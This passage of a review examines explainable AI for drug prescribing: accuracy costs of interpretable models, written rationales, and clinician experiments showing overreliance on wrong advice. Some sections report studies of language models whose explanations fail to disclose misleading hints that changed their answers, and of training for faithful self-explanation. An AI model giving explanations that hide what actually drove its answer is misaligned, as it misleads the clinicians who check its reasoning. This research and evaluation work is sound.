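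A prescriber can't tell from an average gain whether the rationale in front of her is misleading. She could test it by changing the eGFR in the prompt and rerunning the model, several times if its answers vary, but the result would apply only to that patient and that fact.

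## What explanation costs in accuracy

A hospital that wants reasons with its drug recommendations may have to accept slightly worse recommendations. It is hard to tell how much worse, because people use "the cost of explanation" to mean several things. Developers may lower a model's accuracy by restricting it to a form that people can follow, such as a small decision tree, by making it write reasons along with its answer, or by training it to write faithful reasons. Evidence about one of these effects is of little use for estimating the others.

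### Defining the cost

The cost of a readable form is the gap between the best policy of any form and the best policy of that form:

cost(Π) = max V(π) over all policies − max V(π) over the policies in Π

V(π) is again the policy value, or expected outcome. Π is a class of readable policies, such as all decision trees of depth three, which use at most three questions per patient. The cost can't be negative, because the search over all policies includes these trees.

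A tree learned from records usually falls short of the best possible tree as well. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) calls this shortfall the regret, and the two add up:

V(best policy) − V(learned tree) = cost(Π) + regret

Most published comparisons measure neither the accuracy lost by restricting a model to a tree nor the accuracy lost in learning that tree from limited data. They compare a learned tree with a learned black box, which also falls short of its best possible version. With few patients, the black box may fall further short than the tree does, so the learned tree can be more accurate even when the best possible tree is less accurate than the best possible black box.

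How much accuracy a decision tree loses also depends on the algorithm that learns it. The standard algorithm picks one split at a time and never revises it. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes policy trees, which are learned by searching for the tree of limited depth with the highest policy value. This search takes more computing, but researchers who skip it may blame the tree form for losses that the standard algorithm caused.

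### Depth against readability

In an invented example, five yes-or-no risk factors determine which of two drugs suits a woman with a bladder infection. Each factor is present in half of all women, independently of the others. Fosfomycin is better for women with at least three factors, and nitrofurantoin is better for the rest. Within a week, 82% of women recover on the better drug and 50% on the other, so the best policy has a value of 82%.

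Suppose a tree checks only one factor and recommends fosfomycin if it is present. Fosfomycin is the better drug for a woman with that factor if she also has at least two of the other four, which happens in 11 cases out of 16. By symmetry, the tree is right equally often when the factor is absent. It therefore picks the better drug for 68.75% of women, and 50 + 32 × 0.6875 = 72% recover.

| Most questions per woman | Leaves | Women on the better drug | Women who recover | Cost |
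|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 66% | 16 points |
| 1 | 2 | 68.75% | 72% | 10 points |
| 3 | 6 | 81.25% | 76% | 6 points |
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 82% | 0 |

(A limit of two or four questions does no better than one or three, because an even number of answers can tie.)

The tree of depth three would fit on a card, but of every 100 women treated by it, six who would have recovered under the best policy would not. The tree of depth five does as well as the best policy and takes at most five steps for each woman, but a doctor who wants to check the whole policy has to read 20 leaves.

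A simpler way to write the same policy is to count the risk factors and give fosfomycin if there are three or more. The six-point loss therefore comes from using trees of depth three, and this counting rule is also readable but loses no accuracy. Lists of rules can likewise be simpler than the equivalent tree. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) gives an example of two rules, each with three conditions, that require a tree of depth four, which can have up to 16 leaves.

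### Rudin's case that the cost is often zero

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When data are limited, many different models usually predict almost equally well. Rudin argues that with so many models, some are likely to be simple, though developers who believe in a trade-off may not look for them.

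Rudin cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct problems in the data, and the most accurate models it found were simple. Rudin also cites COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, yet according to Rudin it is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes.

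Long lists of inputs also lead to data-entry errors when a model is in use. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Tests on clean data don't measure the resulting loss of accuracy.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The rule would keep most black boxes out of prescribing, because it is hard to prove that no such model exists.

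The main reply to Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not lose accuracy is that it works best for tables of meaningful variables, such as laboratory results and diagnoses. Rudin mostly limits the claim to such data. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains with images, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. But much of the information that guides a prescription is in free-text notes and scans. A decision tree can use a note only after a person or another model has turned it into a variable, such as "frail: yes". If a language model does this, the tree's path is still readable, but a black box produced one of the variables it depends on.

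Rudin's two examples also involve predicting events, with the true outcome of every case in the records. Choosing a drug requires comparing how a patient would do on each option, but the records contain the outcome only for the option the patient received. In the simulation by Tschernutter and colleagues, where the benefit depended on a combination of four variables, ordinary trees did far worse than hyperboxes and neural networks.

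### Trees against black boxes on treatment tasks

Recent comparisons on tables of patient data mostly find that explainable models are slightly less accurate. *Digital Twin Monitoring System for Chronic Disease Patients* used a simulation-based test to compare models that predict which class of drug a patient with high blood pressure should get. A decision tree with at most four questions per path was right in 96.5% of cases, compared with 98.9% for gradient boosting (a sum of many small trees) and 99.5% for a random forest. The developers chose the tree because doctors can read its rules.

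The difference of three percentage points means about 35 wrong drug classes per 1,000 patients, compared with five for the random forest. All three scores are much higher than one would expect from real prescribing, which suggests that fairly simple rules determined the right answers in the simulation. The loss of accuracy could be larger with real patients.

Trees sometimes lose nothing, as when those of Matsson and colleagues predicted doctors' choices for rheumatoid arthritis better than a neural network did.

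The loss in performance can also depend on how researchers derive the readable model from the black box. *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (2026) starts with a neural network that chooses treatments, then fits a simple model around each patient to imitate it. On patient records, these simple models had an estimated value of −2.922, compared with −2.800 for the network (more negative is better), so they lost nothing by this estimate. A version that used LIME instead did considerably worse, with a value of −2.413.

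The readable version's small advantage over the network may be chance, since it would be odd for a copy to outperform the original. It also explains less than a decision tree does. Its weights differ from patient to patient, so a doctor can read the reasons for one recommendation but can't check the whole policy.

A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-based prediction of tuberculosis treatment failure*, covers the related task of predicting whose treatment will fail, rather than which drug to give. Of the 30 studies that named a best model, nine named a random forest. Another nine named a model that a person can read, either a single decision tree (five) or a form of logistic regression (four), which adds up weighted facts about the patient. These counts don't show how much the models differed in accuracy, but readable models would seldom perform best if black boxes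 had a large advantage on this task.

An older study favors trees even more, but it is weak evidence. *Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Algorithms for Predicting Response to Corticosteroid Treatment* (Myska, Genzor and colleagues, 2023) compared nine algorithms on 281 patients with lung damage after COVID-19. The decision tree came first, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups of patients) of 73.5%, while the random forest scored 70.0%. The test included only 57 patients, so the tree classified about 42 correctly and the random forest about 40.

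The researchers had also picked the input variables partly by their importance to a decision tree, which gave the tree an advantage. The task differed somewhat from what the title suggests, because they labeled patients as ones who should get corticosteroids if their lungs had not recovered well after about three months, even if they had already taken the drugs. The inputs included the total dose and the length of treatment, which a doctor can't know when deciding whether to start.

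### Making a model write its reasons

The cleanest way to measure how much accuracy a model loses by writing out its reasons is to have it answer the same questions twice, once giving only the answer and once writing a chain of thought first. Comparing separately trained models is nearly as clean if they differ only in whether they learned to write reasons.

Two comparisons of drug-choice models trained with and without written reasoning had opposite results. Training MediRec to write reasons made it match doctors' prescriptions slightly less well, while TxAgent, which uses its written reasoning to select what to look up, did much worse when trained without it.

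Written reasons can also affect a model that never reads them before answering. In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) used notes from a nurse telephone line in Alberta to train small language models to choose among 12 levels of care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

The model first learned to write rationales from the notes, then to predict the level of care and explain a given level. Early in the second stage it explained the correct level, but as training went on it increasingly had to explain its own prediction, which might be wrong. In use, it predicts first and explains afterwards, so the rationale can't influence the prediction it accompanies. Any effect on accuracy comes from what the model learned while practicing explanations.

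Each score below is a macro F1, which gives rare levels of care the same weight as common ones, averaged over three runs. The older method also trains a model on answers and reasons, and its two scores come from different ways of choosing the final version.

| Model | Answers only | Older method with reasons | Reason2Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 52.7 | 52.7, 52.1 | 55.9 |
| T5-Base | 57.1 | 53.3, 54.5 | 59.9 |
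| T5-Large | 56.9 | 58.1, 59.4 | 60.6 |

For T5-Base, learning to write reasons lowered the score by up to 3.8 points with the older method and raised it by 2.8 with the new one. The model, the notes and the task were the same, so the cost depended on the training method. (The answers-only score for T5-Large varied by about seven points between runs, so the gains in that row are less certain.)

Some of the improvement may come from the extra training stage. Without it, T5-Base scored 58.3, only about one point above the version trained on answers alone.

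The gain doesn't seem to require the nurses' real reasons either. In the main experiment, another language model wrote the rationales after seeing the note and the nurse's decision. In a smaller test that began with these model-written rationales, switching to the nurses' own in the second stage raised the score only from 50.1 to 50.8. Practice at justifying decisions may teach a model which facts matter, even if the justifications don't describe how anyone decided. Hasan and colleagues scored the rationales for quality but did not test their faithfulness.

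### A claim that accuracy and explanation rise together

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* that accurate predictions and good explanations both come from understanding the data well. Their system, the Reflective Cognitive Architecture (RCA), predicts diseases and doesn't recommend drugs. A language model first reads a patient's data and makes a prediction using a written list of rules. A second step collects the errors and revises the rules, and a third checks the revised rules against statistics for all the training patients.

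The paper illustrates this with blood clots around catheters in cancer patients. One rule classed chemotherapy patients as high-risk if their D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, was above 0.50, but it was wrong about a patient with a level of 0.58. The exception proposed in the second step, for levels between 0.4 and 0.6, fitted little more than that patient. The third step replaced it with a broader rule that patients with a D-dimer below 1.12 and a normal ratio of two types of white blood cell are less likely to have a clot.

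On this task, RCA with GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy of all the systems tested, at 87.3%. But clots were rare, and the published scores make it possible to work out how many each system found among the 63 test patients:

| System | Accuracy | Clots found, out of 4 | False alarms, out of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA with GPT-4.1 | 87.3% | 1 | 5 |
| RCA with Qwen2.5-72B | 77.8% | 2 | 12 |
| CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting | 74.6% | 2 | 14 |
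| GPT-4.1 alone | 17.5% | 3 | 51 |
| Answering "no clot" every time | 93.7% | 0 | 0 |

RCA made GPT-4.1 more accurate mainly by making it predict far fewer clots, but GPT-4.1 with RCA missed three of the four real ones. With Qwen2.5, RCA's advantage over CatBoost was two fewer false alarms. On a diabetes dataset, the best version of RCA classified 65 of 83 patients correctly, and CatBoost classified 63 correctly.

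The link to explanation quality is also weak. Doctors, or a language model imitating their scoring, rated explanations for clarity, logic, agreement with medical evidence and balance. Qwen3-235B was right about only 20.6% of patients in the clot test, yet its explanations scored slightly higher for clarity and logic than those of RCA with GPT-4.1. Shao and colleagues report in an appendix that they found no direct correlation between accuracy and explanation scores. However, removing any of RCA's main steps lowered both accuracy and explanation ratings in the clot test, which is the best evidence for their claim.

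None of these ratings measures faithfulness. The model is instructed to give its prediction before the explanation and not to limit itself to the rules. So although the list of rules is readable, a prediction need not follow from it the way it would from a decision tree.

### Training for faithful reasons

Models whose explanations disclose what influenced their answers might be less accurate than models whose explanations don't. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *MedOmni-45°*, using seven language models and 1,804 multiple-choice medical questions. They asked each question without a hint to measure accuracy, then with seven kinds of misleading hint. Their safety score combined how well a model resisted the hints with how often its explanation mentioned a hint that had changed its answer.

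More accurate models tended to have lower safety scores (correlation −0.53). GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 82.8%, but usually didn't acknowledge the hints. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model trained to reason at length, was the least accurate, at 78.2%, and acknowledged them most often.

The correlation across these seven models is too weak to support the universal trade-off that Ji and colleagues claim. If the two scores were unrelated, a sample of seven would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in five. The models also differ in size, developer and training data, any of which could affect both scores. Qwen3-32B was among the three models with the best balance between safety and accuracy, and its accuracy of 81.8% was only one point below GPT-4o's. Nobody trained any of the models to be more faithful for the study, so the correlation can't show how such training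 would affect accuracy.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to explain their answers faithfully, using general questions rather than medical ones. The method inserts a word or an opinion into a question and checks whether the answer changes. For example, one question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word.

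The reward during reinforcement learning is:

r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is true; otherwise r = 0

A model loses the reward whenever it mentions something that made no difference, so it can't get full reward by mentioning everything. Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between what changed the answers and what the explanations mentioned. For inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the right answer, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.664 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.607 for Qwen3-8B. For inserted words, it reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

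The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but mostly not to new kinds of influence. Llama learned to disclose the influence of inserted words, but the correlation was only 0.178 when it was tested on opinions. A clinical model that had learned to mention a consultant's preference might therefore still fail to mention the influence of a clinic's prescribing habits. The explanations also became shorter, perhaps because a model that mentions less has fewer chances to mention the wrong thing. Shorter explanations might leave out context that is useful to a prescriber.

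Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether the models' answers got worse. The reward applied only to the explanations, which the models wrote after answering, so the training did not directly target the answers. But the same weights produce both, so training the explanations can also change the answers. A simple test would be to score the answers to the same questions before and after training.

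### Where a trade-off has been measured

The best evidence that restricting a model to an interpretable form lowers its accuracy comes from tables of patient data, where researchers can train a decision tree and a black-box model on the same records. The loss in accuracy is often a few percentage points or less, and sometimes zero. It should be larger where the right treatment depends on notes and images, or on combinations of facts that a short tree can't represent.

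For language models, the clearest evidence of a loss comes from MedGuideX, which lost 2.7 points of accuracy, mostly on diagnosis and exam questions, when its training also rewarded its reasons. But that reward favored medically correct reasons rather than faithful ones. It is still unknown how much accuracy models lose when they are trained to give faithful reasons for drug choices.

Many other comparisons mix the effect of explanation with other effects. Decision2Care, which logs its probabilities, was less accurate at diagnosis than a text-writing agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. The gap disappeared when the same agent ran on GPT-OSS-120B, so it may reflect the language model rather than the auditable log. Differences in training data can also make explanation seem to improve accuracy. In the triage test by Hasan and colleagues, T5-Large with Reason2Decide scored 60.6, while Qwen3-32B,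 a model 40 times its size, scored 28.0. T5-Large had learned from about 171,000 of the nurse line's notes, but Qwen3-32B had no training on the task.

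## How explanations change what prescribers do

A system that gives reasons may lead to better prescriptions than a slightly more accurate one that doesn't, if the reasons help doctors reject its mistakes. The reasons could also lead to worse prescriptions by making wrong recommendations sound right. Only experiments with people can show which happens.

Suppose a system recommends pivmecillinam for the 67-year-old woman with a bladder infection and a penicillin allergy, citing her low eGFR and her recent trimethoprim. Researchers could measure four outcomes in the doctors who read such advice:

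| Outcome | What researchers want to know |
|---|---|
| Trust | Do doctors say that the system is reliable, or that its reasons are good? |
| Agreement | Do they prescribe the drug it recommends? |
| Correct decisions | Across all patients, how often do they choose a suitable drug? |
| Detection of wrong advice | When the system is wrong, as it is here, how often do they reject its advice? |

A rationale that makes doctors agree with the system more often will raise the share of correct decisions if the system is usually right. It will also raise overreliance, or following the system when it is wrong. The clinicians' preference for the rationales of VERDICT and MedGuideX is evidence only about trust.

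For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues reviewed 82 studies in which people judged AI explanations. They note that most papers on evaluating explanations concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. They excluded 19 papers because the AI was simulated. That rule keeps the review close to real systems, but simulation is a convenient way to control when the advice is wrong.

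### Antidepressants with four kinds of explanation

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice, eight with a correct simulated recommendation and four with a wrong one. Five experts had rated every drug for every patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best one (1).

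The recommendations came with one of four explanations:

- none
- a placebo, which stated only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- a list of four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as favoring sedating drugs for people with insomnia

Without advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. Here are their scores with advice:

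| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of facts | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

A clinician who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Clinicians who received recommendations averaged 0.356, almost the same as without them, because they mostly ignored the correct ones. Wrong recommendations lowered the average to 0.299.

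The list of facts was the only explanation with which clinicians scored significantly lower with wrong advice than with no advice, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It is unclear whether the list made wrong advice more persuasive, because the 95% intervals for the scores with the list and with no explanation (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345, both for wrong advice) overlap widely. It is safer to conclude that none of the explanations reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice.

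The explanations differ in what a psychiatrist can check. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs. A list of facts about the patient can be true without stating why any of them favors venlafaxine, so it gives the psychiatrist no reason for the choice that she could dispute. A prescribing rule connects a fact to a drug, and she can compare that connection with what she knows. The scores for wrong advice fit this account, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

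Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the advice as more useful, but those who called themselves extremely familiar chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

### Doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested advice from the AI Clinician, the sepsis system. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patient cases. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the variables that had most influenced the AI's choice.

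| Added information | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/hour | 0.04 µg/kg/minute |
| AI's doses | 90 ml/hour | 0.05 µg/kg/minute |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 ml/hour | 0.05 µg/kg/minute |

Doctors who were shown the AI's doses, with or without an explanation, prescribed significantly differently from doctors who saw the same patients without advice. Seeing other doctors' doses made no significant difference. Adding an explanation to the AI's doses had no measurable further influence.

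These figures include changes in either direction, and nobody knows the ideal dose for such patients, so they don't show whether prescribing improved. The explanation may have contained too little information to affect prescribing. Several doctors said the listed variables didn't seem physiologically plausible. On average, doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings didn't follow the explained advice more closely. Doctors' ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor measure of whether it changed a prescription.

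*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a more realistic test with six simulated patients, in which some of the AI's recommended doses were deliberately unsafe. Physicians changed their prescription after seeing the AI's advice in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Those whose first dose was far from their colleagues' average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so a hospital couldn't use unusual prescribing to identify the doctors at risk.

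Clinicians may also accept only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use explained sepsis recommendations on real patient cases. The explanations generally raised confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored the advice and some trusted it, but many negotiated, following one part and rejecting or delaying another. For example, a doctor might start the vasopressor but hold back the fluid until she sees the next blood pressure reading. Separate reasons for each part could help her do this, whereas a single overall justification makes her more likely to accept or reject the whole recommendation.

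### Deliberately wrong advice

Wrong advice has its largest effects in diagnosis. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

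In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This percentage can't be compared with the mammogram results, because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Correct advice fixed an initial mistake in 29 assessments, so judgments that crossed the clinical threshold got worse more often than better. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias, the tendency to favor automated output over contradictory information, appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

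The evidence so far gives little reason to think a rationale would have helped these readers. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained substantial errors.

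The antidepressant experiment is old, but it remains the clearest test of how explanations affect drug choice, because it varied both whether the advice was wrong and what explanation came with it. Its explanations were much simpler than the paragraphs that language models now write. Those paragraphs could be either more persuasive or easier to check.

### Citations that help and mislead

Many newer systems explain their answers by showing retrieved evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, most of them about diagnosis or treatment. After answering alone, they saw CORA's answer and its passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer,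 and could then change their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, 17 of them when CORA was wrong. What they did when they and CORA disagreed depended heavily on whether they thought that a passage supported CORA:

| Physician's view of the passages | CORA right, physician wrong: adopted CORA's answer | CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer |
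|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The effect of such advice on the number of correct decisions is roughly:

net gain = R × a − W × (1 − k)

R is the number of decisions where the AI is right and the physician is wrong, and a is the share of these in which the physician adopts the AI's answer. W is the number of decisions where the AI is wrong and the physician is right, and k is the share of these in which the physician keeps her answer. When a passage seemed to support CORA, physicians gained 93 correct answers and lost 15. When no passage seemed to support it, they gained 17 and lost two.

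Passages that seemed supportive helped so much because CORA was right in most of these disagreements. If a weaker system were right in 100 disagreements and wrong in 100, and physicians behaved the same way, they would gain 77 correct answers and lose 65 with seemingly supportive passages, a net gain of 12. Without such passages, they would gain 34 and lose eight, a net gain of 26. Persuasive citations are therefore more dangerous when a system is more often wrong in cases where its doctors are right.

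The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to switch may have been more willing to see support. The study also had no group without citations, so some of the overall gain could have come from thinking about the question twice.

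The likely mechanism is that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct. If a system showed the woman's doctor a genuine guideline passage that lists pivmecillinam for bladder infections, the passage would support the drug in general but not mention the woman's allergy. The doctor might feel she had checked the advice when she had checked only part of it.

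### Trust in an agent's reasoning

An agent's trace offers more to check than a citation does. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to judge AI answers to 315 cases from exams, textbooks and similar sources, including 115 about treatment. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, answered once with tools such as literature search and once without them. GPT-4o, an older model, answered without showing any reasoning.

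Physicians preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84.1% of cases and 89.6% of treatment cases, most often because it cited literature and guidelines. In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heart. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it first considered adenosine, then took the asthma into account, looked up a guideline and switched to verapamil, the reference answer. A doctor can confirm each of these steps in a minute or two.

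The physicians' trust only partly followed accuracy. They also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. With tools, o3 gave 110 right answers and 205 wrong ones. The physicians ranked 105 of the right answers first, but also 49 of the wrong ones, so about a third of its top-ranked answers were wrong. They preferred its reasoning even more often, in 265 cases, and its answer was wrong in at least 155 of them.

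Yan and colleagues call the 49 cases overreliance, but the physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong. The ranking also exaggerates distrust of correct answers, since only one can come first when two models are right. The results are good evidence that visible tool use makes reasoning more convincing, but because no physician in the study made a treatment decision, they are weak evidence about what doctors would prescribe.

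*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, November 2026) offers a conceptual explanation for such trust, without an experiment. It argues that a chain of thought contains phrases a person might use when deliberating, which encourages readers to treat the system as a mind that can make judgments. That alone doesn't make them defer to it, since people don't ask every thinking person to calculate a drug dose. Readers defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do, a belief that comparisons of "AI versus clinicians" have encouraged.

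The evidence in this section doesn't justify Lack and colleagues' conclusion that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. In the asthma case, a doctor without the model's reasoning would see only "verapamil" and would have to work out for herself why the usual drug was unsuitable. Their argument applies better to reasons that a reader has no practical way to check.

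### Who checks the reasons

Checking also takes experience. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare with 16 nephrology and obstetrics clinicians. AICare predicts death within a year for dialysis patients, or premature birth, but doesn't recommend drugs. It shows the risk over time, the measurements that influenced the prediction most and a written summary. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five without it.

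| Outcome | Without AICare | With AICare | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 47.5 | 41.6 | Yes |
| Confidence in own assessment, out of 5 | 3.29 | 3.71 | Yes |
| Accuracy (eight clinicians) | 62.5% | 72.5% | No |

The clinicians became more confident with AICare, but there is no clear evidence that they became more accurate. They made 29 correct assessments out of 40 with it and 25 without it. Senior clinicians went from 14 to 20 correct out of 25, and junior clinicians went from 11 to 9 out of 15. These numbers are too small to show that AICare helped senior clinicians and harmed junior ones, but the possibility is worth testing.

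Screen recordings of 12 of the clinicians suggest how such a difference could arise. The nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the three junior ones, and compared past trends with current results about four times as often. Zhu and colleagues describe the seniors as testing the AI's logic and the juniors as using its summary to organize their own analysis.

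Showing the system's reasons also exposed some errors. In one case, the written summary flagged a digestive disease although the patient's record showed none, and a chief physician remarked that doctors can't trust a conclusion that contradicts common sense. But a doctor who usually looked at albumin and potassium said the system's emphasis on sodium had broadened her thinking. An unexpected reason may reveal a mistake in the system or a gap in the doctor's reasoning, and the doctor needs enough knowledge to tell which.

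In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior nurse said that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. This creates a difficulty for designers, because junior staff may also be the least able to challenge the explanations.

### Showing reliability in place of reasons

A system could instead show the doctor how far to trust it. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 272 members of the public, who judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups of participants had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. To estimate the AI's reliability for each person being judged, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict its mistakes. Each leaf of the tree contained similar people, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about the people in that leaf.

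| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Telling people the overall accuracy added almost nothing, since it doesn't help them identify which predictions to doubt.

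*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article by some of the same researchers, applies these results to physicians. It states that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results show something less favorable. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that both reliability signals were suitably low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. The table shows the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to people who saw only its prediction:

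| Signal | AI right | AI wrong, signal low | AI wrong, signal high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| AI's accuracy for similar people | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

When the signal was misleadingly high, people who saw the accuracy for similar cases had nearly twice the odds of following a wrong prediction as people with no signal. Their odds were lower than those of people who saw the confidence score, but not significantly. Across all eight errors, neither signal significantly changed how often people followed the AI. The improvement in accuracy therefore came mainly from people following the AI more often when it was right.

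The experiment also can't show whether reliability signals work better than reasons, because no group received reasons. Behzad and colleagues considered showing the path through their tree but decided that it would overwhelm people. Two older experiments, on the public rather than clinicians, come closer to a comparison. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), adding an explanation to an AI's prediction did not significantly improve accuracy. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), adding information about the AI's uncertainty did improve accuracy, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). These were separate experiments, and their effects were small.

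Prescribers can use a system's accuracy record to judge how careful to be, and its rationale to find a specific problem. If the antibiotic system showed that it had been right for only 60% of similar patients, the woman's doctor would know to be careful, but not what to look for. If it had been right for 95% of women with poor kidney function, the doctor might relax, even though this patient's allergy makes her one of the exceptions. A rationale that names the drug as a penicillin would let the doctor see that it conflicts with the allergy.

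### Matching the explanation to the decision

Many of these results seem to be explained by how easy the AI's output is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, summarizes earlier experiments on people that found explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. In prescribing, this favors short reasons that connect a fact in the record to a rule about the drug, such as "eGFR 38, below the cut-off of 45". Allergies, interactions and dose limits suit this format.

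No simple rule gives the right sepsis dose, so a list of influential variables leaves the doctor with nothing definite to confirm. Showing how reliable the system is on similar patients may be more useful, provided that this has been measured well and the system warns about kinds of patients it has rarely seen. When the choice depends on published evidence, the system should show the exact passage and make clear whether it supports the drug for this patient or merely mentions it. None of these studies compared all these formats on the same prescribing task, so these pairings of format and decision are reasonable guesses based on how each format works.

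When prescribers see the advice may matter as much as its format. The experiments summarized in *Trusting the Tool* also found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Deciding first isn't a complete safeguard, since Chanda's physicians did so and still gave up correct answers. Deciding first and checking the advice also take time. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

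Clinicians want more practical explanations than researchers often assume. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to act on a system's output, while the experts emphasized technical details and performance figures. The clinicians reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with errors. None of the experiments described here tested patients choosing their own treatment, so they can't show whether explanations that suit prescribers would also suit patients.

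## Limits of explanation in high-stakes treatment

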